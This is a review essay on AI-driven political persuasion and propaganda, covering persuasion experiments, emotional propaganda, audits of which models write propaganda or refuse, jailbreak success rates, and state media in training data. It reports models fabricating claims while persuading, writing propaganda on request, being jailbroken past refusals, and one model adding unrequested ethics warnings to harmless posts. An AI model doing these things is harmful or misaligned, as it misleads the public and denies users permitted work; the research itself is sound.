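In one task, participants used a chatbot to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. They tended to move towards the chatbot's side, even when it was the opposite of their own party's. There were exceptions. For example, conservative chatbots did not measurably increase Republicans' support for conservative positions, perhaps because Republicans already held them. On liberal topics, liberal chatbots had no more effect than the neutral chatbot, which also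 moved people to the left.

In the other task, participants divided a city's remaining funds among four services, showed the chatbot their plan and then revised it. Democrats who used a conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who used a liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 points more.

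Just over half of the participants with a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, but the chatbot influenced them about as much as it influenced the others. The liberal, conservative and neutral chatbots emphasised different aspects of the budget, such as security or fairness, but did not differ significantly in the persuasion techniques they used. Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects. They varied the chatbots' political slant, not their emotional tone, although Peng and Yang cite the experiment as evidence that emotionally charged messages persuade more.

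Warning people about AI persuasion in advance may protect them better than relying on them to notice it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that showing randomly chosen participants a general warning before they talked with a persuasive model helped protect them.

Labelling the chatbot as foreign seems to have less effect. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, told 403 Americans that they would be debating with either an American chatbot called DiscoveryAI or a Chinese one called ZhengheAI. Both were GPT-4o. Before the conversation, participants had less faith in the Chinese chatbot's good intentions, though not in its competence. On average, participants moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference.

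This label comes closer to testing foreign propaganda than the labels that only named a machine as the author. Still, it named a Chinese company, not the Chinese government, and neither topic concerned China. The topics were whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security and whether social media makes people stupid. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest difference.

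### From paid volunteers to the targets of propaganda

All these participants had agreed to join a study that involved talking to a chatbot or a stranger, and in the election experiments they knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Propaganda usually reaches people who did not ask for it and can scroll past, so the share who engage matters as much as the effect on those who do. If 2% of people approached by a chatbot held a full conversation and moved 13 points, the average effect on everyone approached would be about a quarter of a point. If 20% read an article and moved six points, the average would be 1.2 points. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* cites an estimate that the cost of getting voters to talk to a chatbot limits its use compared with broadcasting.

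A covert account that poses as a person may also give itself away if it sends 300 words within a second. In the institute's study, participants found the slowed-down models more human-like, but those models had lost their advantage over people. The propagandist could still save on wages, since a program can hold thousands of slower conversations at once.

The situation is different when people open the chatbot themselves. In Fisher and colleagues' topic task, about 81 percent of opening questions asked what the topic was, as someone might ask a search engine. A government that controlled a popular chatbot could reach such users without seeking them out, and many would not notice a slant.

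Most of the positions in these experiments were also ordinary in a democracy, such as support for a major party's candidate. The results don't show whether a chatbot could convince people that the United States had faked reports of a chemical attack. People might resist such a claim more because it is extreme, or less because few of them know enough to dispute it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which conversations with AI led people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so a chatbot may be able to persuade people of extreme claims too.

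The election and policy experiments took place in the United States, Canada, Poland and Britain, where people can usually argue with a chatbot without fearing the police. Under an authoritarian government, a user who suspects that officials read the conversation might agree with everything the chatbot says without believing it.

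## Experiments on emotional messages

Besides giving reasons, a propagandist can try to make readers angry, frightened or proud. Peng and Yang claim that emotionally charged political messages persuade more, which implies that they work better than the same case made calmly. The claim is hard to test because "emotional message" may mean a text that contains emotional words, one that makes readers feel something, or one that changes what they think or do through that feeling. An article can call a hospital fire "heartbreaking" and leave its readers unmoved, and readers who do feel sad may keep their opinions.

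Researchers measure a message's emotional tone by counting words or having people rate the text. They measure its emotional effect by asking participants how they feel, and its effect on opinions and actions by comparing participants with a control group. Researchers studying emotional propaganda often measure only one or two of these and assume the rest.

### How emotional a text is

The easiest way to measure emotion in a text is to count words that a dictionary associates with particular emotions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) did this for essays before and after editing. Human editors typically changed the density of emotional words by less than 5 percent in any category, while language models generally increased it, especially for words related to positivity and trust. So if a researcher has a model polish a calm text for comparison with an emotional one, the result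 may be less calm than intended.

Ratings by people come closer to what a reader experiences, but people disagree. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), Chen, Greschner and colleagues had annotators rate the emotional appeal of short arguments. The correlation between annotators' ratings was only 0.2, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Annotators disagreed on just 2 of 20 examples when judging whether a rewritten argument had kept its original reasoning. A separate group of raters reached similar conclusions about which sets of texts were more emotional on average, so the averages are more dependable than the rating of any single text.

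Agreement can be much higher when the question is narrower. In *Does Negative Propaganda against Foreign Rivals Cultivate Regime-Stabilizing Attitudes?*, an anonymous conference manuscript on Chinese state media, two coders judged whether posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, were negative about foreign democracies and, if so, whether they reported suffering, chaos or instability there. Their agreement was 0.82 on a scale that corrects for chance. But they were judging the posts' subject matter, and the assumption that such posts frighten people still needed testing.

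Having a language model judge the tone may not help. Peng and Yang warn that models classify emotionally charged content less reliably than topics or positions.

### Anger at foreigners

The clearest evidence that state propaganda arouses emotion comes from human-made videos. *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* (Mattingly and Yao, 2022) studied what it calls soft propaganda, which is more entertaining and believable than heavy-handed displays of a government's strength. Mattingly and Yao showed more than 6,800 people in China real videos from television dramas, state-backed social media accounts and state newscasts. Each video had hundreds of thousands or millions of views, and the selection concentrated on foreign violations of Chinese sovereignty.

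The videos made viewers angrier and more hostile to foreigners, and the hostility was still detectable five to seven days later. Viewers were also more likely to sign a petition calling on Japan to apologise for its actions in the Second World War. This result is more informative than another survey answer because signing is a behaviour, although it is easy to sign a petition that the government would approve of.

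The same videos did not change viewers' opinions of the Chinese government's performance or their stated willingness to protest against it. The result on protest is hard to interpret, since people in China may not admit to a stranger that they would protest. Still, the videos apparently turned viewers against foreigners without making them more satisfied with their own government. Whether the propaganda seems to have worked therefore depends on whether researchers measure anger or approval of the government.

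Mattingly and Yao found lasting effects from the most emotionally rousing soft propaganda. This fits the idea that emotion makes propaganda stronger, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of anger, because a rousing television drama also differs from a dull newscast in its story, images and actors.

### Fear of foreign democracies

The manuscript on Weibo is about fear and draws on more than 800,000 posts from five news accounts, including the *People's Daily* and the Xinhua News Agency. Its author narrowed these to about 154,000 posts that mentioned foreign countries or related terms, then hand-coded a sample and used it to train a classifier, which was right about 82 percent of the time. Before 2020, between a quarter and a half of the state-owned outlets' posts in a typical month were negative about Western democracies. At Guancha.cn, a private outlet close to the state's ideology,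 the share was over half in almost every month and generally over three quarters after the pandemic began. Most of the negative posts reported disorder or suffering.

In the accompanying experiment, randomly chosen respondents in China read a post from state-affiliated media about social and political chaos in the United States. They reported more fear than the control group, rated Western democracies lower and were less keen on democratic reform. Their support for the Chinese political system did not rise significantly.

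Like the nationalist videos, this propaganda damaged the image of foreigners without improving the government's own. A government worried about demands for reform might be content with that, because dissatisfied citizens have less reason to demand change if they think the alternative is gun violence and disorder.

### Mixed feelings in Türkiye

The protest experiments in Türkiye that The Loop describes also measured feelings. The researchers surveyed 2,312 people several months before the 2023 election campaign and another 3,974 during it. They used two videos that the Turkish government had produced to project power. The videos contained little explicit argument.

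Supporters of the government reported a stronger sense of belonging to society after watching the videos, while opponents reported more anger and anxiety. The videos deterred opponents from protest before the campaign and made supporters more inclined to take part in pro-government action. Averaging over all viewers would have obscured these differences.

Among opponents, the two feelings probably also worked against each other. Psychologists have found that anger tends to move people to act, whereas anxiety makes them more cautious. A video that arouses both could thus encourage protest and discourage it at once. The overall effect on protest is a sum:

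total effect = direct effect + (change in anxiety × effect of anxiety on protest) + (change in anger × effect of anger on protest)

Suppose a video raises anxiety by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and each point of anxiety lowers the share of people willing to protest by 10 percentage points. The added anxiety then lowers that share by 4 percentage points. If the video also raises anger by 0.3 points, and each point of anger raises the share by 10 percentage points, the added anger raises it by 3 percentage points. If the video affects willingness only through these two emotions, the share falls by 1 percentage point. Most surveys would be too small to detect that change, even though the video raised both emotions and each affected willingness to protest.

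### Whether the feeling does the work

Researchers call this kind of calculation a mediation analysis. In Türkiye, the analysis indicated that the emotional reactions accounted for part of the effect on people's willingness to act. In the Weibo experiment, it indicated that fear accounted for a substantial part of the effect and the other emotions measured accounted for none.

These results are weaker evidence than the experiments they come from. The researchers randomly assigned who saw the propaganda, so the difference in fear between the groups is a real effect of the propaganda. But they did not randomly assign fear, so to estimate how it affects opinions, the analysis has to compare people who became more frightened with people who became less so, and these people may differ in other ways. For example, people who already distrusted democracy might find a post about American chaos both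 more alarming and more convincing. Fear would then seem to cause an opinion they already held.

The information in the post is another possible cause. A respondent who reads about shootings could reasonably think less of a country because of what they learned, true or exaggerated, without feeling any fear. According to the manuscript, the pattern was largely the same among respondents who already knew a lot about Western politics and so had less to learn. This weakens the explanation, but a better test would give everyone the same facts and change only how emotionally the text presents them.

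### Adding emotion to a bad argument

In a test of this kind, Chen, Greschner and colleagues started with short textbook examples of bad reasoning, such as the argument that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them. Language models then added emotion without changing the logic, for example by inviting the reader to imagine the ferret darting playfully round the room, adding a personal story, or swapping neutral words for loaded ones.

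The researchers first checked a sample of 200 rewritten arguments. The models had made them more emotional in 94 percent of cases and preserved the faulty reasoning in 89 percent. In 74 percent, however, annotators found a different emotion from the one the researchers had asked for. For example, a model told to write something frightening might produce something sad.

In the main study, groups of three people judged 1,000 arguments, of which 200 were originals and 800 were emotional versions. Participants reported feeling an emotion in only about half of their judgements, but the rewriting still made them worse at identifying fallacies. They scored 0.56 on the original arguments and about 0.48 on the emotional ones, which is 14.5 percent lower, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed fallacies and wrong labels.

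The emotional arguments were hardly more convincing, though, with an average rating only 0.04 standard deviations higher. Loaded words impaired participants' ability to spot fallacies the most, but arguments containing them were slightly less convincing than the originals. Added stories raised the ratings most, by roughly an eighth of a standard deviation.

Such ratings had little room to change, because 59 percent of them were the lowest possible score. Textbook fallacies are meant to be bad arguments, and real propaganda may contain much better ones. The study also included no sound arguments, so its results can't show whether participants became worse at telling good reasoning from bad or just less inclined to object to anything.

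The differences were larger when the researchers grouped the judgements by the emotions participants reported. Arguments that aroused fear, sadness or enjoyment were around 0.3 standard deviations more convincing than average, while those that aroused anger or disgust were less convincing than those that aroused no emotion. This again compares people who happened to react differently, and a person who accepts a warning is more likely to be frightened by it.

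In an earlier study, summarised by Chen, Greschner and colleagues, Chen and Eger had GPT-4o add emotion to arguments or remove it. In more than half of the cases, this did not change how convincing people found the argument. In the rest, emotion helped more often than it hurt. On this evidence, emotional wording gives an argument at most a modest and unreliable advantage in how convincing it seems. Neither study measured whether anyone changed their mind.

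### Facts against stories in conversation

The British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues did measure changes in opinion, on a far larger scale. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults took part in three studies, in which one of 19 language models argued for one of 707 political positions. The models ranged from some small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, then among the most advanced available. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

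In each conversation, the researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. One told it only to be as persuasive as it could, and another told it to concentrate on facts and evidence. Others told it to tell stories, show that similar people agreed with the position, connect the position to the participant's moral values, or use deep canvassing, a doorstep campaigning technique that draws out a person's views before arguing. The remaining two mixed several methods.

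The model was never instructed to make people afraid or angry, so these experiments don't directly test that kind of emotional appeal. Storytelling and moral appeals are the nearest equivalents, and neither was nearly as persuasive as the instruction to use facts. Facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the simple instruction to be persuasive. No other strategy improved on the simple instruction by more than 1.37 points, and moral appeals and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the simple instruction.

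The number of checkable claims in a conversation helps explain the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues counted 466,769 such claims in about 91,000 conversations and found that strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of opinion change. The strength of this relationship is very uncertain because there were only eight strategies to compare, and the confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.99. But the pattern also appeared when the researchers used participants' own reports of how much they had learned instead of the number of claims.

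The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several replies would persuade a participant most, and had the chatbot send that reply. With two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, this added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect. The smaller of the two became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The second model had learned from changes in opinion and had no instruction to prefer facts, yet the replies it selected contained more checkable claims.

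Argyle, in the *Science* commentary reposted by e-mc2.gr, notes that information is not the main way people persuade one another in conversation. Stories and sympathy may be less persuasive when they come from a chatbot, since it has no experiences of its own to share. Participants in the British experiments knew from the consent form that they might talk to an AI, so the experiments can't rule out that a moving story would be more persuasive from a covert account posing as a refugee or a veteran.

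### What the extra facts cost in accuracy

Another model with access to web search checked the claims, and its ratings correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. The share fell when the researchers told models to concentrate on facts. The table shows the results from the third study. In each cell, the first number is the average for the other seven strategies and the second is for the instruction to use facts.

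| Model | Effect on opinion, in points | Checkable claims per conversation | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.5 → 10.4 | 3 → 11 | 90% → 84% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 → 15.4 | 9 → 28 | 78% → 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 8 → 22 | 82% → 72% |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13 → 35 | 73% → 45% |

The newer GPT-4o made roughly ten inaccurate claims per conversation when it concentrated on facts, and about two otherwise. Participants reported learning more from conversations in which a larger share of the claims was inaccurate.

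The table also shows that the effect of an extra claim varies. At 0.3 points per claim, Grok-3's 22 extra claims should have added nearly seven points to its effect, but they added less than three. Perhaps people can take in only so many facts in a few minutes, or perhaps Grok-3's extra claims were too poor to help.

The falsehoods look more like a by-product of the method than the reason it works. Models that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. Telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive either. A model that has to supply dozens of facts on, say, rail fares probably runs out of accurate ones. When the researchers trained open-weight models to imitate earlier successful conversations, accuracy rose by about five percentage points, but persuasiveness did not change significantly.

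Finally, the researchers identified the conversations in which the combination of model, training and instructions was expected to have the greatest effect. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among participants who had disagreed at the start. Each contained about 22 checkable claims, and 30 percent of these claims were inaccurate. A team that simulates propaganda and aims for the strongest effect is therefore likely to tell its participants many untrue things, even if it never asks the model to lie.

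### Exceptions to the rule about facts

Argyle reports that in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, chatbots became substantially less persuasive when they were not allowed to use facts. They were also less persuasive when they discussed a candidate's personality rather than policy.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) object in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that such a ban could make a model worse at conversation in general. They ran two experiments, on raising the US federal minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants, with 19,145 participants recruited online. They gave some models Hackenburg and colleagues' instruction to use facts and told others simply to persuade. Taken together, the models were no more persuasive when instructed to use facts.

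The instruction to use facts made GPT models markedly less persuasive. In the second experiment, in November 2025, GPT-5 increased the share of participants on its side by 20.4 percentage points with the plain instruction and by only 11.0 points when told to use facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each did about three points better when told to use facts, but differences of that size could be due to chance.

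To find out why, Chen, Kalla and Le had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. The amount of evidence and numbers in a conversation was practically unrelated to how far the participant's opinion moved. Validating the participant's concerns or feelings and appealing to moral values were both associated with larger shifts, while challenging the participant's position was associated with smaller ones. Urging the participant to do something, such as call a state representative, had the strongest link to persuasion.

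This may not mean that emotional appeals work better than facts, because the chatbots chose these techniques during the conversation, and their choice may have depended on how it was going. A chatbot is more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone who has begun to agree, and to argue with someone who hasn't. When Hackenburg and colleagues assigned moral appeals at random, chatbots using them were less persuasive than chatbots simply told to persuade. Because of the random assignment, this result is better evidence of what moral appeals do, at least for the older models.

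So the advantage of dense information does not hold for every model. It may also be harder to produce on purpose than the British experiments suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the elite debaters in the UK AI Security Institute's study made 54 percent more checkable claims after coaching but were not significantly more persuasive. However, the increase was only 1.6 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would have added about half a point, too little for the study to detect.

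### The evidence behind Peng and Yang's claim

None of this research supports a general rule that emotional political messages are more persuasive. The two studies that Peng and Yang cite for the rule do not test it. In the main text of their article, Goldstein and colleagues describe comparing propagandists' articles with GPT-3's, original prompts with edited ones, and all of GPT-3's output with a selection of it. They did not vary the tone of the articles or ask readers how they felt, so their results can't separate any effect of emotion from the effect of the claims.

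Fisher and colleagues varied a chatbot's political slant, not its emotional tone. If anything, their results suggest that a chatbot can influence people through what it emphasises, without trying to be especially emotional. Both studies show that generated political text can change people's answers, but Peng and Yang attribute a different finding to them.

The opposite claim has less support than it appears to. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) states that prompts for emotional messages seem to persuade less than prompts for logical ones, and cites two studies, one of them by Bai and colleagues. But the experiments by Bai and colleagues compared messages written by people with messages written by a model, so they provide little evidence about the effect of one writer changing the tone of the same message.

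Combining emotion with argument may work better than either alone. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) analysed replies that challenged the opinion in an online post. Purely emotional replies persuaded people 42 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for replies that combined logic, emotion and the writer's authority or experience. The writers chose their own methods, so the difference may exist because better writers used more of them. In the same study, language models acting as judges accepted purely emotional replies only 24 percent of the time. A researcher who used a simulated audience to compare emotional and factual propaganda could therefore underestimate how well the emotional version works on people.

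The experiments with state media show that governments can arouse anger and fear, and that these feelings accompany changes in attitudes to foreigners, democratic reform and protest. But the best evidence on political persuasion by text suggests that information works better than stories or moral appeals, though some models are exceptions. Classifiers that look for loaded language and appeals to fear could therefore miss a chatbot that makes 28 factual claims in a calm tone, even if ten of them are false.

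## Audits of model output

Unlike the experiments described so far, audits mostly do not require people to read propaganda or argue with it. Researchers give a model a fixed set of requests and score the answers, usually with a second program, so a study can cover thousands of propaganda articles while only a few annotators read any. In some audits, researchers ask for propaganda outright to see what models write and which ones refuse. In others, they ask ordinary political questions and check whether the answers contain a government's official line.

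### Propaganda on request

Jose and colleagues built two detectors by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. One classifies whole articles as propaganda or not. Many of its examples came from a collection that labels every article from a website with a reputation for propaganda as propaganda. This rule is crude because such websites can also carry ordinary news, so three annotators reread 500 of the articles, and the researchers kept only those on which at least two agreed. On test articles, the detector scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 would mean no missed propaganda and no false alarms.

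The other detector looks for rhetorical techniques one sentence at a time and is less reliable, with an average score of 0.82. It originally covered six techniques, but the researchers dropped one (casting doubt on someone's credibility) because the detector and the human annotators agreed too little about it. The remaining five are name-calling, loaded language, appeals to fear, flag-waving, and exaggeration or minimisation.

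Jose and colleagues reduced 1,000 news articles, 553 of them propaganda, to one thesis statement each, on subjects such as Saudi plans to cut oil production and the Irish border in the Brexit negotiations. They then had GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 write articles from these statements. When they asked for propaganda, the detector classed 99 percent of GPT-4o's and Mistral's articles and 77 percent of Llama's as propaganda. When they asked for ordinary articles, it classed none of GPT-4o's as propaganda, but 14 percent of Llama's and about a quarter of Mistral's.

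GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral all used more loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving than human propagandists. GPT-4o used about three times as much flag-waving and four times as many appeals to fear as the human writers, and Mistral used twice as many appeals to fear. Llama used about a third as much name-calling as the human writers and Mistral about half as much, while GPT-4o used a similar amount.

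Part of the excess may come from the request itself, because Jose and colleagues openly asked the models for propaganda, which invites a textbook version that uses every device. A covert propagandist who wants an article to pass as journalism would probably ask for something calmer. The human articles in the comparison also came from websites with a reputation for propaganda, whether or not a government was behind them, so they may be a poor guide to how Iranian or Russian state writers work. The technique detector also makes mistakes, such as flagging a report that raw sugar prices were "languishing" as loaded language, and a prayer for "our state" after an earthquake as flag-waving.

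Jose and colleagues suggest that the models' emotional and patriotic language may explain why machine-written propaganda persuades people. But their study didn't include readers, so it can't test this explanation. The 99 percent figure does show that two widely used models would write recognisable propaganda on nearly any subject for anyone who asked.

### Training a model not to write it

Jose and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, an instruction before the request telling the model not to write propaganda, but the detector still classed 99 percent of GPT-4o's articles as propaganda. They then tried to change a model itself, the open-weight Llama 3.1. They assembled pairs of articles on the same thesis, one propaganda and the other not. In each pair, one was an existing news article and Llama had written the other as its counterpart.

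They compared three ways of training on this material. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the ordinary articles and trains the model to write like them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both and adjusts the model so that the ordinary article becomes more probable in comparison with the propaganda. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) does both jobs in one training run, by reducing a combined penalty:

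penalty = failure to imitate the ordinary article + weight × how likely the propaganda is in comparison with the ordinary article

The researchers then asked each version of the model to write propaganda on 250 new theses, using a prompt that had not appeared in training.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles classed as propaganda | Propaganda techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 77% | 24.1 |
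| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

Two annotators read 50 of the ORPO model's articles without knowing their origin, and their judgments agreed with the detector's results. One judged 49 articles free of propaganda, and the other judged all 50 free of it.

This reduction is large, but it is mainly in style. Both articles in a training pair had the same thesis, so the model learned to write about a thesis differently but not to avoid false or one-sided theses. A calm article claiming that the United States had faked reports of a chemical attack would count as a success by this measure, even if it persuaded just as many readers.

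The remedy also works only if whoever runs the model adopts it. A company can fine-tune the model behind its own chatbot, but a propagandist who has downloaded the original Llama 3.1 has no reason to switch to the fine-tuned version.

### Which models refuse

Jose and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-4, o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but all four refused to write the propaganda. GPT-4o, also made by OpenAI, did write it.

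Refusals were rare in the first generations of language models. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, sent 2,200 requests to 13 models released between 2019 and 2024. The requests were for false information about how to vote in British towns and invented stories about members of parliament. Only three models, Llama 2 and Google's Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro, explicitly refused more than a tenth of the requests on either subject. These three refused more often when the text was supposed to come from a right-wing person than from a left-wing one. Models that refused the harmful requests also tended to refuse some harmless questions about elections.

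Williams and colleagues also asked 2,340 people in Britain to tell the models' output from human writing. For nine of the 13 models, participants mistook the output for human writing more than half of the time. The researchers note that much of this material looks innocuous on its own, which helps explain why so few models refused to write it.

Models comply less often with more blatant requests. *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) collects 585 requests for help with political abuses such as censorship, surveillance and war crimes, including 74 for propaganda. Claude Sonnet 4 gave harmful help with 5 percent of the propaganda requests, GPT-4o with 20 percent and the small open-weight model Mistral-7B with 59 percent. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 97 to 98 percent for Mistral-7B, but that is not the baseline rate. Success rates near 100 percent came from deliberate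 attacks, such as tampering with a model's internal numerical values.

GPT-4o thus complied about a fifth of the time in one audit and nearly always in the other. The audits differ in both their scoring and their requests. A typical request in *SocialHarmBench* is for a campaign that treats dissent as treason, while Jose and colleagues supplied theses from the news. A model's refusal rate applies only to the set of requests it was tested on.

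The most informative audit of more recent models uses claims that governments are actually spreading. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) collects about a million items a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. A program extracts the claims, keeps those that would do serious harm if people believed them, and discards any that an automated fact-check finds to be true. The researchers then ask models to write social media posts promoting a sample of these claims, without mentioning where the claims came from. They count a model as complying if its post leaves the claim as harmful as it was or makes it more harmful.

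In July 2026, compliance rates among 17 models ranged from 9 to 91 percent. To find out why some models had low rates, Quelle and colleagues also requested posts about uncontroversial facts, such as Finland joining NATO, and about well-documented facts that the Chinese government dislikes, such as the violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests. The table shows compliance rates for eight of the models.

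| Model | Claims from state campaigns | Uncontroversial facts | Facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 76% | 99% | 92% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Claude Haiku's low figure is partly due to its general caution about political posts. It often added unrequested advice about journalism ethics, even to harmless facts, and the scoring program counted this as weakening the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time but removed most or all of the harm from the claim in 35 percent of its answers. The three small Ministral models, also from Mistral, made the claim worse in over 60 percent of their answers by inventing details or sources.

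The Chinese models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote readily about uncontroversial facts but seldom about facts critical of China. A filter run by Kimi's company blocked 55 of 200 such requests before the model could answer. Some of the two models' refusals therefore look like censorship rather than protection against propaganda, although GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, barely shows this pattern. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports a similar gap for four Chinese models. In English, DeepSeek refused 90 percent of requests about China and 11 percent of those about foreign countries.

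That audit also tested how often refusals could be overcome by jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. Of the requests each model had first refused in English, jailbreaks later succeeded on 8 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, 64 percent for GPT-5.5 and 88 percent for DeepSeek.

Developers also test their own models. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 94 and 90 percent of simulated conversations with someone running an influence operation. Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and carry out a whole campaign without a person directing each step. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. With the safeguards removed, Opus 4.7 and the more advanced Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic says they would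 still need substantial human direction. Anthropic has an interest in reporting good results, but these figures are broadly in line with the low compliance that Quelle and colleagues measured in its models.

Newer models are not always stricter. Claude Opus 5 complied with 13 percent of the requests in *InfoOps Bench*, compared with about 3 percent for its predecessor. A propagandist also needs only one model that complies. The most compliant models in July 2026 were small, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that some small models wrote single messages about as persuasive as those of the leading commercial models. Refusals by the most advanced models may therefore hinder article writing less than work that needs more skill, such as running a campaign unaided.

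### How state media gets into a model's answers

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited models without asking them for propaganda. They argue that a government that controls its country's media also shapes much of the text available in the country's language, and that models trained on such text from the internet then favour the government when they answer in that language. They support this with six studies, the first five about China, and concede that none would be decisive alone.

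They first checked whether Chinese state media appears in training data. They collected about 730,000 articles that the authorities had either scripted for newspapers or distributed through an official app for studying Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for long stretches of the same wording. About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched. That is 1.64 percent of the total, and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, up to 24 percent matched. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so most of the wording had spread elsewhere before anyone collected it.

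Companies keep the training data of their commercial models secret, so the second study looked for traces of that data in the models' output. The researchers gave models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3 and 10 percent of the phrases almost exactly, which would be very unlikely if the phrases had not appeared in their training data.

The third study is the key experiment because Waight and colleagues changed the training data and measured the effect. They further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model originally trained on very little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, other news from state-controlled media on similar subjects, or general web text. They asked each version 144 political questions about China in Chinese, and had GPT-4o judge whether its answer or the original model's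 was more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra training had no effect, GPT-4o would choose each version's answer about half the time.

After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the government almost 80 percent of the time. Training on the other two sets also made its answers more favourable, but to a lesser degree. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country. The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over to languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese.

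The 80 percent is the share of comparisons won, not the share of answers that were propaganda. The experiment probably also exaggerates how strongly state media affects a commercial model, because the scripted articles came near the end of training, and text that a model sees late tends to influence it more. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* advises caution for this reason, but the experiment does establish that the mechanism can work.

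The fourth study tested commercial models for the same pattern. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance, so the model was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese. When a language model judged the answers, the gap between languages was wider for larger models than for smaller ones from the same company. The gap also appeared in the fifth study, which used questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

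Chinese speakers might write more favourably about China for reasons unrelated to the state. The sixth study addresses this by comparing 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Where the press was freest, the difference was small or reversed. This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, including how much text exists in their languages. Still, anyone who attributes the pattern to patriotism alone would have to explain why it follows press freedom.

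All the models in the published studies are now old, but the researchers repeated the work with newer ones. According to Good Authority, the pattern held for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries.

The researchers found no evidence that any government had tried to influence the models. They worry that a chatbot hides the source when it repeats state media, so a reader who would distrust a party newspaper may accept the same sentence from a seemingly neutral machine. People also pass such text on. In a sample of political requests that Chinese-speaking users made to ChatGPT, half were for a piece of writing, often a school essay or work document.

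A slant in the training data can also bias experiments that simulate propaganda. If a researcher has a model write a "neutral" article in Chinese for the control group, the article could be a mild version of the treatment, and the experiment would then underestimate the effect of the propaganda.

### Chatbots and current falsehoods

Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, drew a sweeping conclusion from these studies in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (2026), telling readers to "expect your chatbot to parrot propaganda". Three months later, a test by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, and the American radio network NPR suggested otherwise.

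NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The testers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. One of the loaded questions asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to the six most widely used chatbots in the United States, all of which could search the web.

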